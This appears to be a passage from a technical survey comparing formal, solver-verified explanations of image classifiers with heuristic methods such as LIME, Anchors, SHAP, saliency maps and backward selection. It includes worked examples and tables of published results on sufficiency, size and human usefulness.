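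A partial list is still useful for testing a map because every pixel in a recorded explanation or class-changing set is relevant. A pixel that isn't on the list may still appear later. For their traffic sign, Izza and Marques-Silva found that the 100 class-changing sets covered only 160 pixels and often overlapped. The relevant pixels may be that concentrated, or the solver may have kept generating similar divisions.

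### Repairing a heuristic explanation

If the highlighted pixels don't suffice, we can add pixels until they do and then remove the superfluous ones. With a ranked map, we use the binary search for $k$ to find how far down the ranking to go. The deletion algorithm then goes through the top $k$ pixels, with at most one check per pixel.

Ignatiev and colleagues have a version for heuristic explanations that are unranked sets of features. It starts with all the features fixed and tries to free those outside the heuristic explanation first, then those inside it, so the ones inside have the best chance of staying. For the pit viper, the repaired explanation kept "no milk" and "no fins", dropped "no hair" and "no teeth", and added "no feathers", "backbone", "no legs" and "tail".

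The same 2019 paper calls an insufficient explanation "optimistic". An explanation that is sufficient but contains unnecessary features is "pessimistic", and the deletion algorithm can shrink it without considering features outside it. If the algorithm cannot remove any feature from a sufficient explanation, the explanation is "realistic".

The repair needs only one check per pixel, but it may add more pixels than necessary. Suppose a map of the linear example highlights only the pixel with weight 4. If we try to free the other pixels in order of increasing weight, the repair adds one pixel and gives {4, 3}. In decreasing order, it adds three and gives {4, 1, 1, 1}. The number of added pixels is therefore only an upper limit on how many the map was missing.

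Class-changing sets give a lower limit on how many pixels a repair must add to the map, much like the pairs that Bassan and Katz used to bound the size of an explanation. We look for one of these sets among the pixels that the map didn't highlight, hold all its pixels fixed, and look for another among the rest. If we find 12 of these non-overlapping sets, every repair must add at least 12 pixels.

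## What comparisons of heuristic and formal explanations have found

Published comparisons rarely apply these tests to neural networks that classify images. Audits that check heuristic explanations with a solver mostly use tabular data, and the comparisons on images cover sizes, rankings or replaced backgrounds instead.

### The black pixels around a handwritten 2

Heuristic and formal explanations can differ in how they treat the background, as in Wu and colleagues' example of a handwritten 2. A method that selects the most prominent segments would keep only those with the stroke, while the formal explanation also fixes black pixels where new white strokes could turn the 2 into another digit.

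The same thing happened in other images. The explanation of a handwritten 1 was scattered across the background, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the fully connected network checking that certain places are not white. For the network that estimates an aircraft's position on the taxiway, some explanations included the bottom middle of the picture, where the centre line might appear. But for traffic signs, the explanations left out most of the surroundings. That network was convolutional and the radius was ten times smaller, so we can't tell which of these changes was responsible.

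If the verifier found a counterexample for each black pixel in a minimal explanation, those pixels are relevant, and a map that marks the whole background as unimportant is wrong about them. But three details limit what we can conclude.

Wu and colleagues reasoned about what a segment-based method would select, but they didn't compare the result with a gradient map, which can give black pixels high scores. Their traversal order also favoured keeping black pixels. They ranked pixels by reversal, which turns black pixels white, so the most influential black pixels came late and had the best chance of staying in the explanation. Another order might have kept fewer of them. To find out whether every explanation of this 2 needs some background, we would have to free all the black pixels at once and run the verifier.

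At a radius of 5%, the value used in the MNIST measurements, a black pixel can brighten by only about 13 of 255 levels. A counterexample is then a 2 with faint changes spread over many pixels, not a 2 with an extra white stroke. Extra strokes explain why a network might need to check the background, but the proof covers only the faint changes.

### VeriX, Anchors and LIME on the same images

Wu and colleagues also compared explanation sizes. On MNIST, VeriX explanations averaged 180.6 pixels, compared with 494.9 for Anchors and 432.8 for LIME. On traffic signs, the averages were 357.0 pixels for VeriX and 452.9 for LIME. VeriX took much longer, at 175 seconds per digit compared with 13 for Anchors and 9 for LIME.

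They then tested whether the anchors were enough to determine the classifier's decision. They took 100 anchors from each image set, laid each one over other images from the same set, and counted an anchor as robust if the class never changed. They left LIME out of this test because robustness isn't its main goal. In one failure, the classifier labeled an anchor for a "keep right" sign on a new background as a "yield" sign with 99.92% confidence.

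The last column of this table, which isn't from their experiment, gives the chance that an anchor survives if it keeps the class on exactly 95% of backgrounds, the default target in Anchors.

| Backgrounds tried | Anchors that held, MNIST | Anchors that held, GTSRB | Expected at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% | 60% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% | 0.6% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% | under 0.1% |

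Only 37 of 100 anchors on MNIST and 15 of 100 on GTSRB held on all 1,000 backgrounds, so most weren't sufficient sets. But Anchors guarantees only that an anchor holds with high probability, and more anchors passed this test than that guarantee requires. An anchor must hold on more than 99.9% of backgrounds to have an even chance of holding on all 1,000. The experiment confirms that an anchor isn't a proof of sufficiency, but it doesn't show that Anchors failed to meet its guarantee.

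The table lists these percentages beside 100% for VeriX, but that figure comes from the proof, not from the same test. The proof covers changes of up to 5% on MNIST and 0.5% on GTSRB, while a new background can turn black pixels white. Wu and colleagues report no test in which they laid VeriX's pixels over other images, and the proof does not rule out that VeriX's explanations would fail such a test.

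The difference in size has the same problem. A formal explanation gets larger when it has to withstand larger changes, as it did for the handwritten 0. When Ignatiev and colleagues allowed digit pixels to take any value in their 2018 experiments, minimal explanations averaged about 500 pixels, nearly the same size as the anchors here. Their networks were much smaller and only distinguished two digits, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but it suggests that VeriX's explanations were small largely because of the radius.

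The size of a LIME explanation is even less informative, because the user decides how many segments to keep. With a third as many segments, LIME would have had the smaller explanations on MNIST, but they might have been worse. Both heuristic methods also have to select whole segments. On another "keep right" sign, strong light in the background spoiled the segmentation, and the anchor included a patch outside the sign.

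A fair comparison would give both methods the same task. For example, we could fix the pixels of each anchor, let the rest change by 5%, and run the verifier. Many anchors might pass, and the deletion algorithm could then shrink them.

### Checking LIME and Anchors on tables of data

In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues ran a solver on heuristic explanations of boosted trees, letting the features left out of an explanation take any value. They used five tables about people and loans, with 9 to 21 features each, and no images. Each model had 50 trees per class.

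The table shows how often an explanation was insufficient, along with the average size of the anchors and of the minimum explanations.

| Dataset | Features | Size of anchors | Size of minimum explanations | Insufficient, Anchors | Insufficient, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult (income) | 12 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| lending | 9 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| recidivism | 15 | 3.3 | 5.5 | 99.4% | 94.1% |
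| compas (reoffending) | 11 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| german (credit) | 21 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 99.7% | 85.3% |

Size accounts for much of this pattern, so the high failure rates partly reflect a choice to keep explanations short. An explanation with fewer features than the minimum cannot be sufficient, and on the german dataset the anchors had about a third of that minimum. On the lending dataset, where the two sizes almost matched, 97% of the anchors were both sufficient and minimal.

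LIME's failures are harder to justify, because it could use as many features as a minimal explanation has and still usually named an insufficient set on four of the five datasets. It failed less often than Anchors on those four, probably because it had more features to work with. On the german dataset, minimal explanations averaged 9.0 features, about four times as many as the anchors. On the lending dataset, where both methods used about the same number of features, LIME failed eight times as often as Anchors.

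The opposite mistake was less common. On the compas dataset, 20.6% of LIME's explanations were sufficient but contained a feature that the solver could remove. For Anchors, this share never exceeded 1.7%.

#### How often an anchor fails

An explanation counts as insufficient even if only one combination of the other features' values, out of millions, changes the class. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues estimated how often this happens with anchors. They wrote the classifier and the anchor as one logical formula and used a program to estimate its number of solutions. An anchor's precision, the share of matching inputs that keep the original class, is the number of solutions with that class divided by the total number of solutions.

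They applied this to binarized neural networks, whose weights and signals are only −1 or 1, on three of the same datasets, with 300 inputs each. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. Their estimates were lower by an average of 0.34 for the adult dataset, 0.25 for recidivism and 0.13 for lending. The true averages are therefore near 0.65, 0.74 and 0.86, all below Anchors' 95% target.

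They then counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features. The differences fell to 0.20 for adult, 0.21 for recidivism and 0.08 for lending. These smaller figures are fairer because Anchors is meant to work near the given input, but those for adult and recidivism are still large.

Part of the difference may arise because the formula treats every combination of feature values as equally likely, including some that may describe people who don't exist, while Anchors draws its samples from an estimate of the real data. An anchor could therefore be right for 99% of actual applicants but only 65% of all possible combinations.

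This method doesn't carry over to photographs because it needs a formula describing which inputs are valid. Narodytska and colleagues note that such a formula may not exist for images.

### LIME and SHAP against the share of explanations

Yu and colleagues used images to compare LIME and SHAP with formal feature attribution, which scores each pixel by the share of minimal explanations that contain it. They trained boosted trees to separate handwritten 1s from 3s, handwritten 1s from 7s, and chest X-rays with pneumonia from normal ones. They explained 15 test images from each task and let freed pixels change by any amount.

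Images of 28 by 28 pixels have too many minimal explanations to list. Yu and colleagues therefore also shrank the images to 10 by 10 pixels, where they could find every explanation and compute the exact shares. For the full-size images, they used whatever their program had found after two hours as the reference.

The table gives Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The last two columns give tau for shares computed from a partial list of explanations.

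| Task | LIME | SHAP | List after 10 seconds | List after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10, 1 or 3 | −0.15 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| 10 × 10, 1 or 7 | −0.33 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| 10 × 10, X-rays | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 28 × 28, 1 or 3 | −0.80 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| 28 × 28, 1 or 7 | −0.79 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| 28 × 28, X-rays | −0.66 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.80 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP often miss how important features really are. On the small digits, though, SHAP did about as well as their own method and took less than a second instead of ten seconds. On the full-size images, their method has an advantage because the reference is a longer run of the same program.

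LIME's values on the full-size images are strange. A random ranking would score close to 0, so −0.80 means that LIME's order was almost the reverse of the reference. Random error in LIME's samples couldn't cause that, but the way the comparison handles ties might. A small set of shallow trees uses only some of the 784 pixels, and all the others have a share of exactly 0, so they are tied.

A bigger problem is that the comparison treats the shares as the truth. In the linear classifier with weights 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, ranking the pixels by weight gives a tau of only 0.48 with the shares (with the usual correction for ties). That is as high as SHAP's best value in the table. A method that measured the effect of every pixel perfectly could therefore get a mediocre score in this test.

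In another experiment in the same paper, with similar results, Yu and colleagues compared the methods using logistic regression on two datasets about software changes that might introduce bugs. Logistic regression is a linear model, the kind LIME fits, so LIME should come close to the real weights. Yet LIME's tau with the shares was 0.05 on one dataset and −0.08 on the other, and SHAP's was 0.00 and −0.13, because the shares and the weights measure different things. Yu and colleagues say their conclusion depends on accepting the share as the correct measure.

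*A Model-Agnostic SAT-based Approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration* (2022) also compares formal explanations with SHAP's on MNIST by eye. It replaces the classifier near the given image with a small random forest of 10 trees and uses a logic solver to list the forest's explanations. The paper calls these visually simpler and clearer than SHAP's. But the proofs hold for the forest, which is an approximation fitted to samples, so the explanations share a weakness with LIME's.

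### Shapley values and irrelevant features

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that exact Shapley values do not necessarily agree with formal explanations any better than SHAP's approximations do. Its examples are all Boolean functions, which take zeros and ones and return 0 or 1, and none is an image classifier.

One of these functions has four features. When feature 1 is 1, the function returns 1 if feature 2 is 1, or if feature 3 is 1 and feature 4 is 0. When feature 1 is 0, it returns 1 only if the other three are all 1. For the input (0, 0, 1, 1) it returns 0, and the minimal explanations are the feature sets {1, 2} and {2, 4}. Feature 2 is necessary because it is in both sets, and feature 3 is irrelevant because it is in neither.

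We can work out the exact Shapley values from the 16 rows of the truth table, treating every row as equally likely:

| Feature | In a minimal explanation? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −0.125 |
| 2 | yes, in both | −0.333 |
| 3 | no | 0.083 |
| 4 | yes | 0 |

The necessary feature gets the largest value, as it should. But the irrelevant feature 3 gets a nonzero value, and feature 4 gets exactly zero although it belongs to a minimal explanation. Sorting the features by the size of these values would put feature 3 above feature 4.

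The values are correct as averages. Six of the 16 rows return 1, including four of the eight where feature 3 is 1, so learning that feature 3 is 1 raises the average output from 0.375 to 0.5. Learning feature 4 raises the average from 0.125 to 0.25 if we already know feature 1, but lowers it from 0.125 to 0 if we already know feature 2. These effects cancel over all the orders in which we can learn the features.

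In an earlier paper, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva set out what we might expect of such scores, for instance that an irrelevant feature gets no importance. They had found by brute-force search functions whose scores violate these expectations, but such a search works only for a handful of features. In the later paper, they prove that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three.

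This means that a Shapley value can't be taken as a sign that a feature is in some minimal explanation. How often the mistake happens is much less clear. Huang and Marques-Silva believe that their constructions cover a significant number of functions, but a function built to cause the problem may have little in common with a network trained on photographs. Irrelevant pixels are also hard to find in a real network, so such mistakes would be hard to count on images.

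### Randomising the network's weights

A saliency map can also fail in a more basic way, by reflecting the image rather than the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and recomputed the map after each step. Since this destroys what the network has learned, the map should change.

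Plain gradient maps changed when the network's upper layers were randomized, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that drops negative signals on the way back through the network, stayed much the same. Guided backpropagation maps look sharp and convincing because they follow the edges in the picture, and a viewer could easily mistake them for an explanation of the decision.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned some of these conclusions in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, arguing that the choice of tasks could partly explain the results. If a picture contains only one prominent object, the maps of two very different networks may both highlight it. Their experiments on simple, specially designed tasks suggested that some of the original criticism applied more to the tasks than to the saliency methods.

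Ignatiev and colleagues say the 2018 test led to conclusions similar to theirs. But the two tests detect different faults. A gradient map can change as it should when the weights change, even if its top-ranked pixels are insufficient for the decision.

### Explanations with one or two percent of the pixels

In the comparisons so far, formal explanations have mostly been the standard, and heuristic ones have fallen short of it. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) report a result in *EXP-CAM* that seems to favour heuristics. Their explanations of MNIST digits contain only 1% to 2% of the pixels, or about 8 to 16, and the classifier still returns the same class with the same confidence. The formal explanations from VeriX contained well over a hundred pixels.

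EXP-CAM trains a small network from scratch for each image, which takes seconds. The network produces a mask that keeps some pixels and sets the rest to 0. Training rewards masks that preserve the class, the probabilities and the signals inside the classifier, and penalises masks that keep many pixels or scattered ones. Training also replaces the removed pixels with random noise and penalises the mask if the class changes.

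On MNIST, Suhail and colleagues show their masks next to abductive explanations for a three-layer network. The abductive explanations cover large connected parts of the digit, but they compare the two by eye and don't report the sizes of the abductive explanations.

The two methods solve different problems. The three-pixel network, which chooses class 1 whenever $6x_1 + 5x_3 \geq 4x_2$, shows why masking needs fewer pixels. For the image (1, 1, 3), masking can keep pixel 1 and set the other two to 0. The left side is then 6 and the right side is 0, so one pixel is enough. If the other pixels can take any value, every minimal explanation has two pixels. The risk to the prediction comes from brightening pixel 2, which masking can only darken.

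Most of an MNIST image is already black, so masking leaves most of the background unchanged. Keeping a black pixel enlarges the mask without changing the masked image, so EXP-CAM's objective does little to favor the background pixels that VeriX included in its explanation of the 2. The noise term favors them somewhat, but random noise is very unlikely to produce the most damaging pattern, whereas a verifier covers every pattern within the radius.

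Suhail and colleagues can check that one particular masked image gets the same class as the original, but a penalty during training can't guarantee the same behavior for all replacements. They nevertheless describe their explanations as "guaranteed to replicate the model's behavior". They leave formal guarantees of minimality to future work.

Masking can also change the classifier's confidence. When the mask kept about 5% of the pixels in a photograph of a dog, the confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. The background had apparently been lowering the confidence, so an explanation of the original decision should arguably include it.

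EXP-CAM works on ResNet-18 and other networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the verifiers have difficulty with pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. It can also help find errors. When one network misclassified a wooden toilet seat as a paint brush, the mask showed mainly the decorative print on the seat. Even without a proof, this is a useful clue, which a developer could test by removing the print from the picture.

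### Typical influence and the worst case

Much of the disagreement in these comparisons comes from the methods' different purposes. LIME and SHAP estimate how much a pixel matters on average over many altered images, while a formal explanation must keep any pixel that matters in even one allowed image.

Suppose that a group of pixels changes the classifier's decision on one altered image in a million. If LIME uses 5,000 samples, there is about a 0.5% chance that they include such an image, so its explanation will almost certainly miss the group's effect. This is reasonable for explaining how the classifier treats ordinary pictures, but dangerous if an attacker can choose the picture.

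Yu and colleagues accept part of this defence. They agree that formal explanations are longer than necessary because a solver also checks combinations of values that never occur in practice.

The defence doesn't cover every failure. The toad that contradicted the explanation for a pit viper was in the dataset. The anchors for the adult and recidivism datasets also failed on about a fifth of the combinations close to the given input. That is too many to be rare exceptions, unless most of those combinations are impossible.

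For images, we don't know how the failures divide between realistic pictures and impossible ones. Wu and colleagues took the backgrounds in their experiment from real images, but a car wouldn't encounter a piece of one traffic sign laid over another. One could separate the two cases by comparing a heuristic and a formal explanation with the same number of pixels, for the same network and image. The verifier would test both at a fixed radius, and a set of realistic pictures that share the fixed pixels would show how often each explanation fails in practice. None of the studies above ran both tests on both kinds of explanation.

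## Whether a small explanation is also a relevant one

Most comparisons of traversal orders and programs are based on which explanation has fewer pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues treat smaller explanations as better when they compare FAME with VeriX+. Wu and colleagues, who designed VeriX+ to make explanations smaller, suggest that future work should also measure "usefulness to humans rather than simply size". A small explanation can be useless, like the empty explanation for a robust network.

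### Three meanings of "relevant"

In the formal sense, a pixel is relevant if it affects the decision. Every pixel in a minimal explanation is relevant in this sense, whether the explanation has ten pixels or five hundred.

Someone looking at a highlighted picture may instead take "relevant" to mean that the pixels lie on the object. For the earlier classifier that recognises horses only by a tag, an explanation consisting of the tag is correct about the decision but isn't relevant in this sense, because it includes no part of the horse. The fault is in the classifier, and an explanation that highlighted the horse would hide it.

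In the third sense, an explanation is relevant if a person can do something with it, such as predict how the classifier will label another picture or notice that the classifier has made a mistake. Only an experiment with people can measure this.

Counting pixels tests none of these directly, and some very small sets of pixels mean nothing to people.

### Backward selection

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, look for what they call a sufficient input subset. This is a small set $S$ of pixels that keeps the network confident when a neutral value, usually the average over the data, replaces all the others:

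$$f_c(x_S) \geq \tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability of the predicted class, $x_S$ is the masked image and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.7. One run of the network checks the condition, but the result covers only this masked image, so the explanation is heuristic.

Their search, backward selection, works as follows:

1. Mask each remaining pixel in turn, in addition to those already masked, and run the network.
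2. Permanently mask the pixel whose loss leaves the probability highest.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order until the probability reaches $\tau$.

The search ranks the remaining pixels again after every removal, whereas the traversal orders of VeriX and VeriX+ score each pixel only once. The classifier with the score $\max(p_1, p_2) + 0.1\,p_3 - 0.5$ shows the benefit of ranking again. For the image (1, 1, 1), removing one pixel at a time ranked $p_3$ first, although the decision doesn't need it. Backward selection first masks $p_1$, which leaves the score at 0.6. Masking $p_2$ next would lower the score to −0.4, while masking $p_3$ would lower it only to 0.5. Backward selection therefore masks $p_3$ and ranks $p_2$ as the most important pixel.

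For a digit with 784 pixels, the search takes 307,720 runs of the network, although those within a round can happen in parallel. It continues until no pixels are left, because the probability can dip below the threshold and then recover, and stopping at the first dip could miss a smaller set.

No single pixel can be dropped from the result, since step 2 has already tried each one, but several together may still be droppable. Masking one pixel can lower the probability and masking a second can raise it again, so the monotonicity that rules this out for formal explanations doesn't hold here.

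Carter and colleagues then mask the whole set they found and search the rest of the image for another. They repeat this until the remaining pixels no longer support the decision. Repeating the search can make up for masking the wrong pixel first. With the score $\max(p_1, \min(p_2, p_3)) + 0.1\,p_2 + 0.1\,p_3 - 0.5$, re-ranking still masks $p_1$ first and gives {$p_2$, $p_3$}, but the second search finds {$p_1$}.

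The method was compared with LIME, with integrated gradients (which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one) and with scores from masking each feature once. On a network that rates beer reviews, the other methods' sets often fell well short of the threshold when limited to the same number of words, and were significantly larger when extended to reach it. This supports re-ranking, but the test used text rather than images, and masking rather than a radius.

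### Confident on five percent of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied backward selection to three kinds of network for CIFAR-10. On average, the networks needed fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 of 1,024, to reach 99% confidence. These sets of pixels look like scattered coloured dots.

They then kept exactly 5% of every image and set the rest to zero. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet20, one of the networks, after training on whole images and after training only on these subsets.

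| Pixels shown | Trained on whole images | Trained on the same kind of subset |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | – |
| 5%, by backward selection | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5%, at random | 10.0% | 50.3% |

Four people who tried to classify 100 of the selected pixel subsets were right 19.2% of the time on average. Guessing would give 10%, and people classify about 94% of whole CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in image regions that mean nothing to a person. They argue that it is hard to notice because the same patterns occur in the test images, so relying on them doesn't reduce test accuracy. A network can do very well on the benchmark and then fail on images from another source.

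The second column of the table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The pixels were chosen by a network that had already classified the whole picture, so their positions may reveal its classification. A new network could learn to infer that classification from the selection, even if the pixels alone would never have been enough. We would then expect it to match the first network's accuracy almost exactly. The subsets also depend heavily on the network that chose them. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but another, trained separately on the same whole images, reached only 25.8% on them.

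The first column is harder to dismiss because the network was trained without masked images, yet its confidence was slightly higher on the dots than on the full pictures.

#### Photographs and their borders

Backward selection is too slow for large photographs, since an image of 90,000 pixels would need about 4 billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues therefore rank the pixels by gradient in each round and mask many at once. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of the image to reach 90% confidence. The pixels that remained for a pizza followed the edge of the plate and the table, and those for a traffic light were in the sky.

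The sufficient sets were concentrated along the borders of the images, and Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. But their gradient version also gave sets heavy in border pixels on CIFAR-10, where the original search did not. An image has many sufficient sets, and which one we find depends partly on the search algorithm, just as formal explanations depend on the traversal order. The border pixels are sufficient, but they may not be the network's main evidence.

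If the network recognises a pizza by its plate, a formal explanation may well consist of the plate, even if it is proved correct. Carter and colleagues warn against methods that favour explanations people find natural, because such methods could make a bad classifier look sensible. In the beer reviews, the sentences that human annotators picked often didn't contain enough information for the network to reach its decision.

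### Ranking by causal responsibility

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) presents ReX, which also looks for a small set of pixels that keeps the class when the other pixels take a fixed value, by default 0. Its ranking gives credit to combinations of regions. ReX divides the image into four parts, covers them in every combination and records which combinations keep the class. It then subdivides the parts in the successful combinations and repeats the test, so credit is concentrated on smaller and smaller areas. By default, it repeats the whole process 20 times with different random divisions.

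The credit is called responsibility. According to *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that suffices alone gets 1, and if the smallest sufficient combination has five parts, each gets 1/5. In the example with $\max(p_1, p_2)$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ get 1 and $p_3$ gets 0, which is the ranking we want. ReX then adds pixels to a blank image, from highest responsibility to lowest, until the classifier outputs the original class again.

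"Causal" here refers to a general definition of explanation that Chockler and Halpern apply to images. An explanation must be sufficient and minimal, and part of it must belong to an actual cause, meaning a set of facts whose change would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other facts held fixed. They prove that this last condition always holds if the pixels don't influence one another and some image would get another class. ReX makes both assumptions, so "causal" there means the same as "minimal and sufficient".

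Chockler and colleagues report that ReX gives the smallest explanations among tools that need only the classifier's outputs. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 ImageNet networks in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, and the sets it found are still far from the smallest possible. On Inception v3, they covered 23.9% of the image on average, compared with 9.1% for the gradient-based search above, which also required 90% confidence. The images and trained weights may differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

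ReX's larger sets may be easier to interpret, because ReX narrows down connected regions while backward selection can pick isolated pixels. Kelly and colleagues cite results that ReX's sets almost always lie within or overlap the object as people outline it. Overlap is a weak test, since a single shared pixel is enough to pass. They still avoid the word "explanation" for most of their paper, because many of the sets are so small that it isn't obvious what they would explain to a person.

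### What the size of a formal explanation tracks

An explanation's size carries some information about the classifier. Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary digit network with one trained partly on adversarial examples, both at a radius of 5%. Each entry in this table is the average size in pixels over 300 images. The adversarial digits came from attacks on a third network.

| Network | Images | Correct predictions | Incorrect predictions |
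|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | original digits | 177.20 | 398.85 |
| Ordinary | adversarial digits | 466.30 | 562.07 |
| Adversarially trained | original digits | 128.22 | 311.14 |
| Adversarially trained | adversarial digits | 298.57 | 536.41 |

Wrong predictions had larger explanations than correct ones in every row of the table, and the adversarially trained network had smaller explanations than the ordinary one throughout. The averages understate the difference between the networks because they leave out images with an empty explanation. Among correctly classified original digits, 4% had an empty explanation for the ordinary network and 52.3% for the adversarially trained one. If we count these as zero pixels, the averages become about 170 and 61.

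Wu and colleagues suggest that adversarial training trains the network to identify the pixels that hold the key information, so that it can rely on fewer. The margin provides a simpler account. In the earlier linear classifier with 200 equal pixels, halving the margin from 100 to 50 would enlarge the explanation from 101 pixels to 151 without changing any pixel's importance. When a network's prediction has low confidence or is easily changed, few pixels can be freed before the prediction might change. Explanation size is then mostly a measure of robustness at the chosen radius, and the larger explanations of wrong predictions need not mean that the network used the wrong parts of the image.

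#### Detecting errors and unfamiliar images

A measure of robustness can still help to detect mistakes. Wu and colleagues took 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions and trained a simple classifier to distinguish them using two numbers, the explanation size and the network's highest probability. The classifier was right 82% of the time on digits and 73% on traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%. Size alone did about as well as the probability, which is available from a single run of the network.

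Errors are much rarer in practice than in this test. Suppose a network is right 94% of the time, and the detector catches 82% of the errors but also flags 18% of the correct predictions. Only about a quarter of the flagged predictions would be errors.

Explanation size did better at recognising images unlike the training data. Wu and colleagues tested a convolutional digit network on 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 pictures and 300 traffic signs, with the pictures and signs cropped and converted to greyscale. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random digit and a random outside image in the right order. Explanation size scored 93% with CIFAR-10 and 98% with traffic signs, higher than the network's probability in both cases.

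This is an easy version of the task, because photographs hardly resemble white digits on black. Average brightness alone might separate many of the photographs from the digits. The method is also slow, since it needs a complete formal explanation for every image.

#### Results that point the other way

Among masked images, the link between size and error is less consistent. Carter and colleagues found that incorrectly classified CIFAR-10 images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones at every confidence threshold they tried. They call this striking because the networks were less confident on those images, which should have made the sets larger. Kelly and colleagues found the reverse on all 15 of their ImageNet networks, with sets between 8% and 63% larger for wrong predictions.

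A formal explanation and a sufficient set on a blank background can disagree about the same image. A few misleading pixels might be enough to produce the wrong class when the rest is blank, while the full image has such a small margin that hardly any pixel can be left free to vary. That can't explain the conflict between the two masking studies, but their different thresholds may. Carter and colleagues used a threshold of 0.99, so they could include only errors that the network made with great confidence. Kelly and colleagues required only that the class stay the same, so they included less confident errors too. The networks and pictures also differed, so this is a guess.

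Researchers also disagree about whether larger or smaller sets are better. Carter and colleagues treat larger sets as an improvement, because people recognise more in them. They found that combining several networks made the sets larger, and so did training with a fifth of the pixels dropped at random. Training this way lowered ResNet20's accuracy on ordinary test images from 92.5% to 91.0% but raised it on corrupted ones from 69.4% to 75.5%. Kelly and colleagues saw the smallest sets in large, accurate networks, and suggest that this may be a sign of overfitting. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest that set size indicates how well a network copes with masked images.

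### Regions and several explanations at once

A hundred scattered pixels are hard to read even if every one matters. The usual remedy is to fix or free whole patches. This made Bassan and Katz's explanations larger, but a larger explanation made of a few connected patches may still be easier to read.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each ImageNet photograph into 49 square patches. They looked for minimal groups of patches that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else was black, using a saliency map to choose which patches to add first. Ten patches or fewer, about a fifth of the picture, were enough for 80% of the 50,000 images. Simply taking the top patches of two established saliency maps, Grad-CAM and I-GOS, achieved this for only about 50%.

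Kelly and colleagues object that an explanation can keep a given share of the original confidence and still change the class. They are right, but an explanation that keeps 90% can change the class only when the original confidence is below about 56%, because otherwise the class still has more than half of the total probability.

Many images had more than one such group. Shitole and colleagues report an average of about two groups per image if the groups share no patches, and about five if two groups may share one patch. Their tables are inconsistent about how common multiple groups are. In one table, their widest search most often found two separate groups, but in another, the same search found only one group in 79% of the images.

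A structured attention graph shows several groups together, with up to three at the top. Each level below removes one more patch and shows the remaining confidence, until it falls below 40%. The graph can show that removing the patch with a bird's head greatly lowers the confidence in one group, while the head isn't needed in another. A saliency map has to combine these two facts into one score for the patch.

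#### A test with 100 people

Shitole and colleagues tested the graphs on sixty students, each of whom saw either a graph, a Grad-CAM map or an I-GOS map. In each of ten questions, the students compared two partly covered versions of a photograph and predicted which one the network would classify with more confidence. Those with graphs got an average of 8.6 questions right, compared with 5.3 and 5.4 for the two maps. Guessing would give an average of 5, so the saliency maps hardly helped.

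Another 40 people saw reduced versions of the graph. One version lacked highlighting for the parts related to an answer, and the other showed only the groups at the top. Both led to significantly lower scores than the full graph. The result for the second version matters for formal explanations, which normally consist of one such group and don't show what happens when part of it is missing. The counterexamples that a verifier finds could show this.

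The questions suited the graphs because they were about covered patches, and a graph lists the network's confidence for many combinations of those patches. The study doesn't show that graphs help people notice errors or predict how a network treats a new photograph. The graphs also took longer to read than the maps.

### Explanations made of learned parts

Soria, Chihani and colleagues consider pixels the wrong unit for explaining a classifier to people. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025), they compute explanations for networks that compare regions of an image with prototypes, which are typical parts learned from the training images. The network takes the highest similarity for each prototype, and each class score is a weighted sum of these similarities.

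In their example, such a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The scores are 47 for emperor and 115 for royal. The usual explanation for this kind of network's prediction is its strongest match, here the royal beak, but that match isn't sufficient to guarantee the prediction. If the similarities to the emperor beak and neck patch rise to 6 and 7, the royal beak is still the strongest match at 8, but the emperor score becomes 137 and the network predicts emperor.

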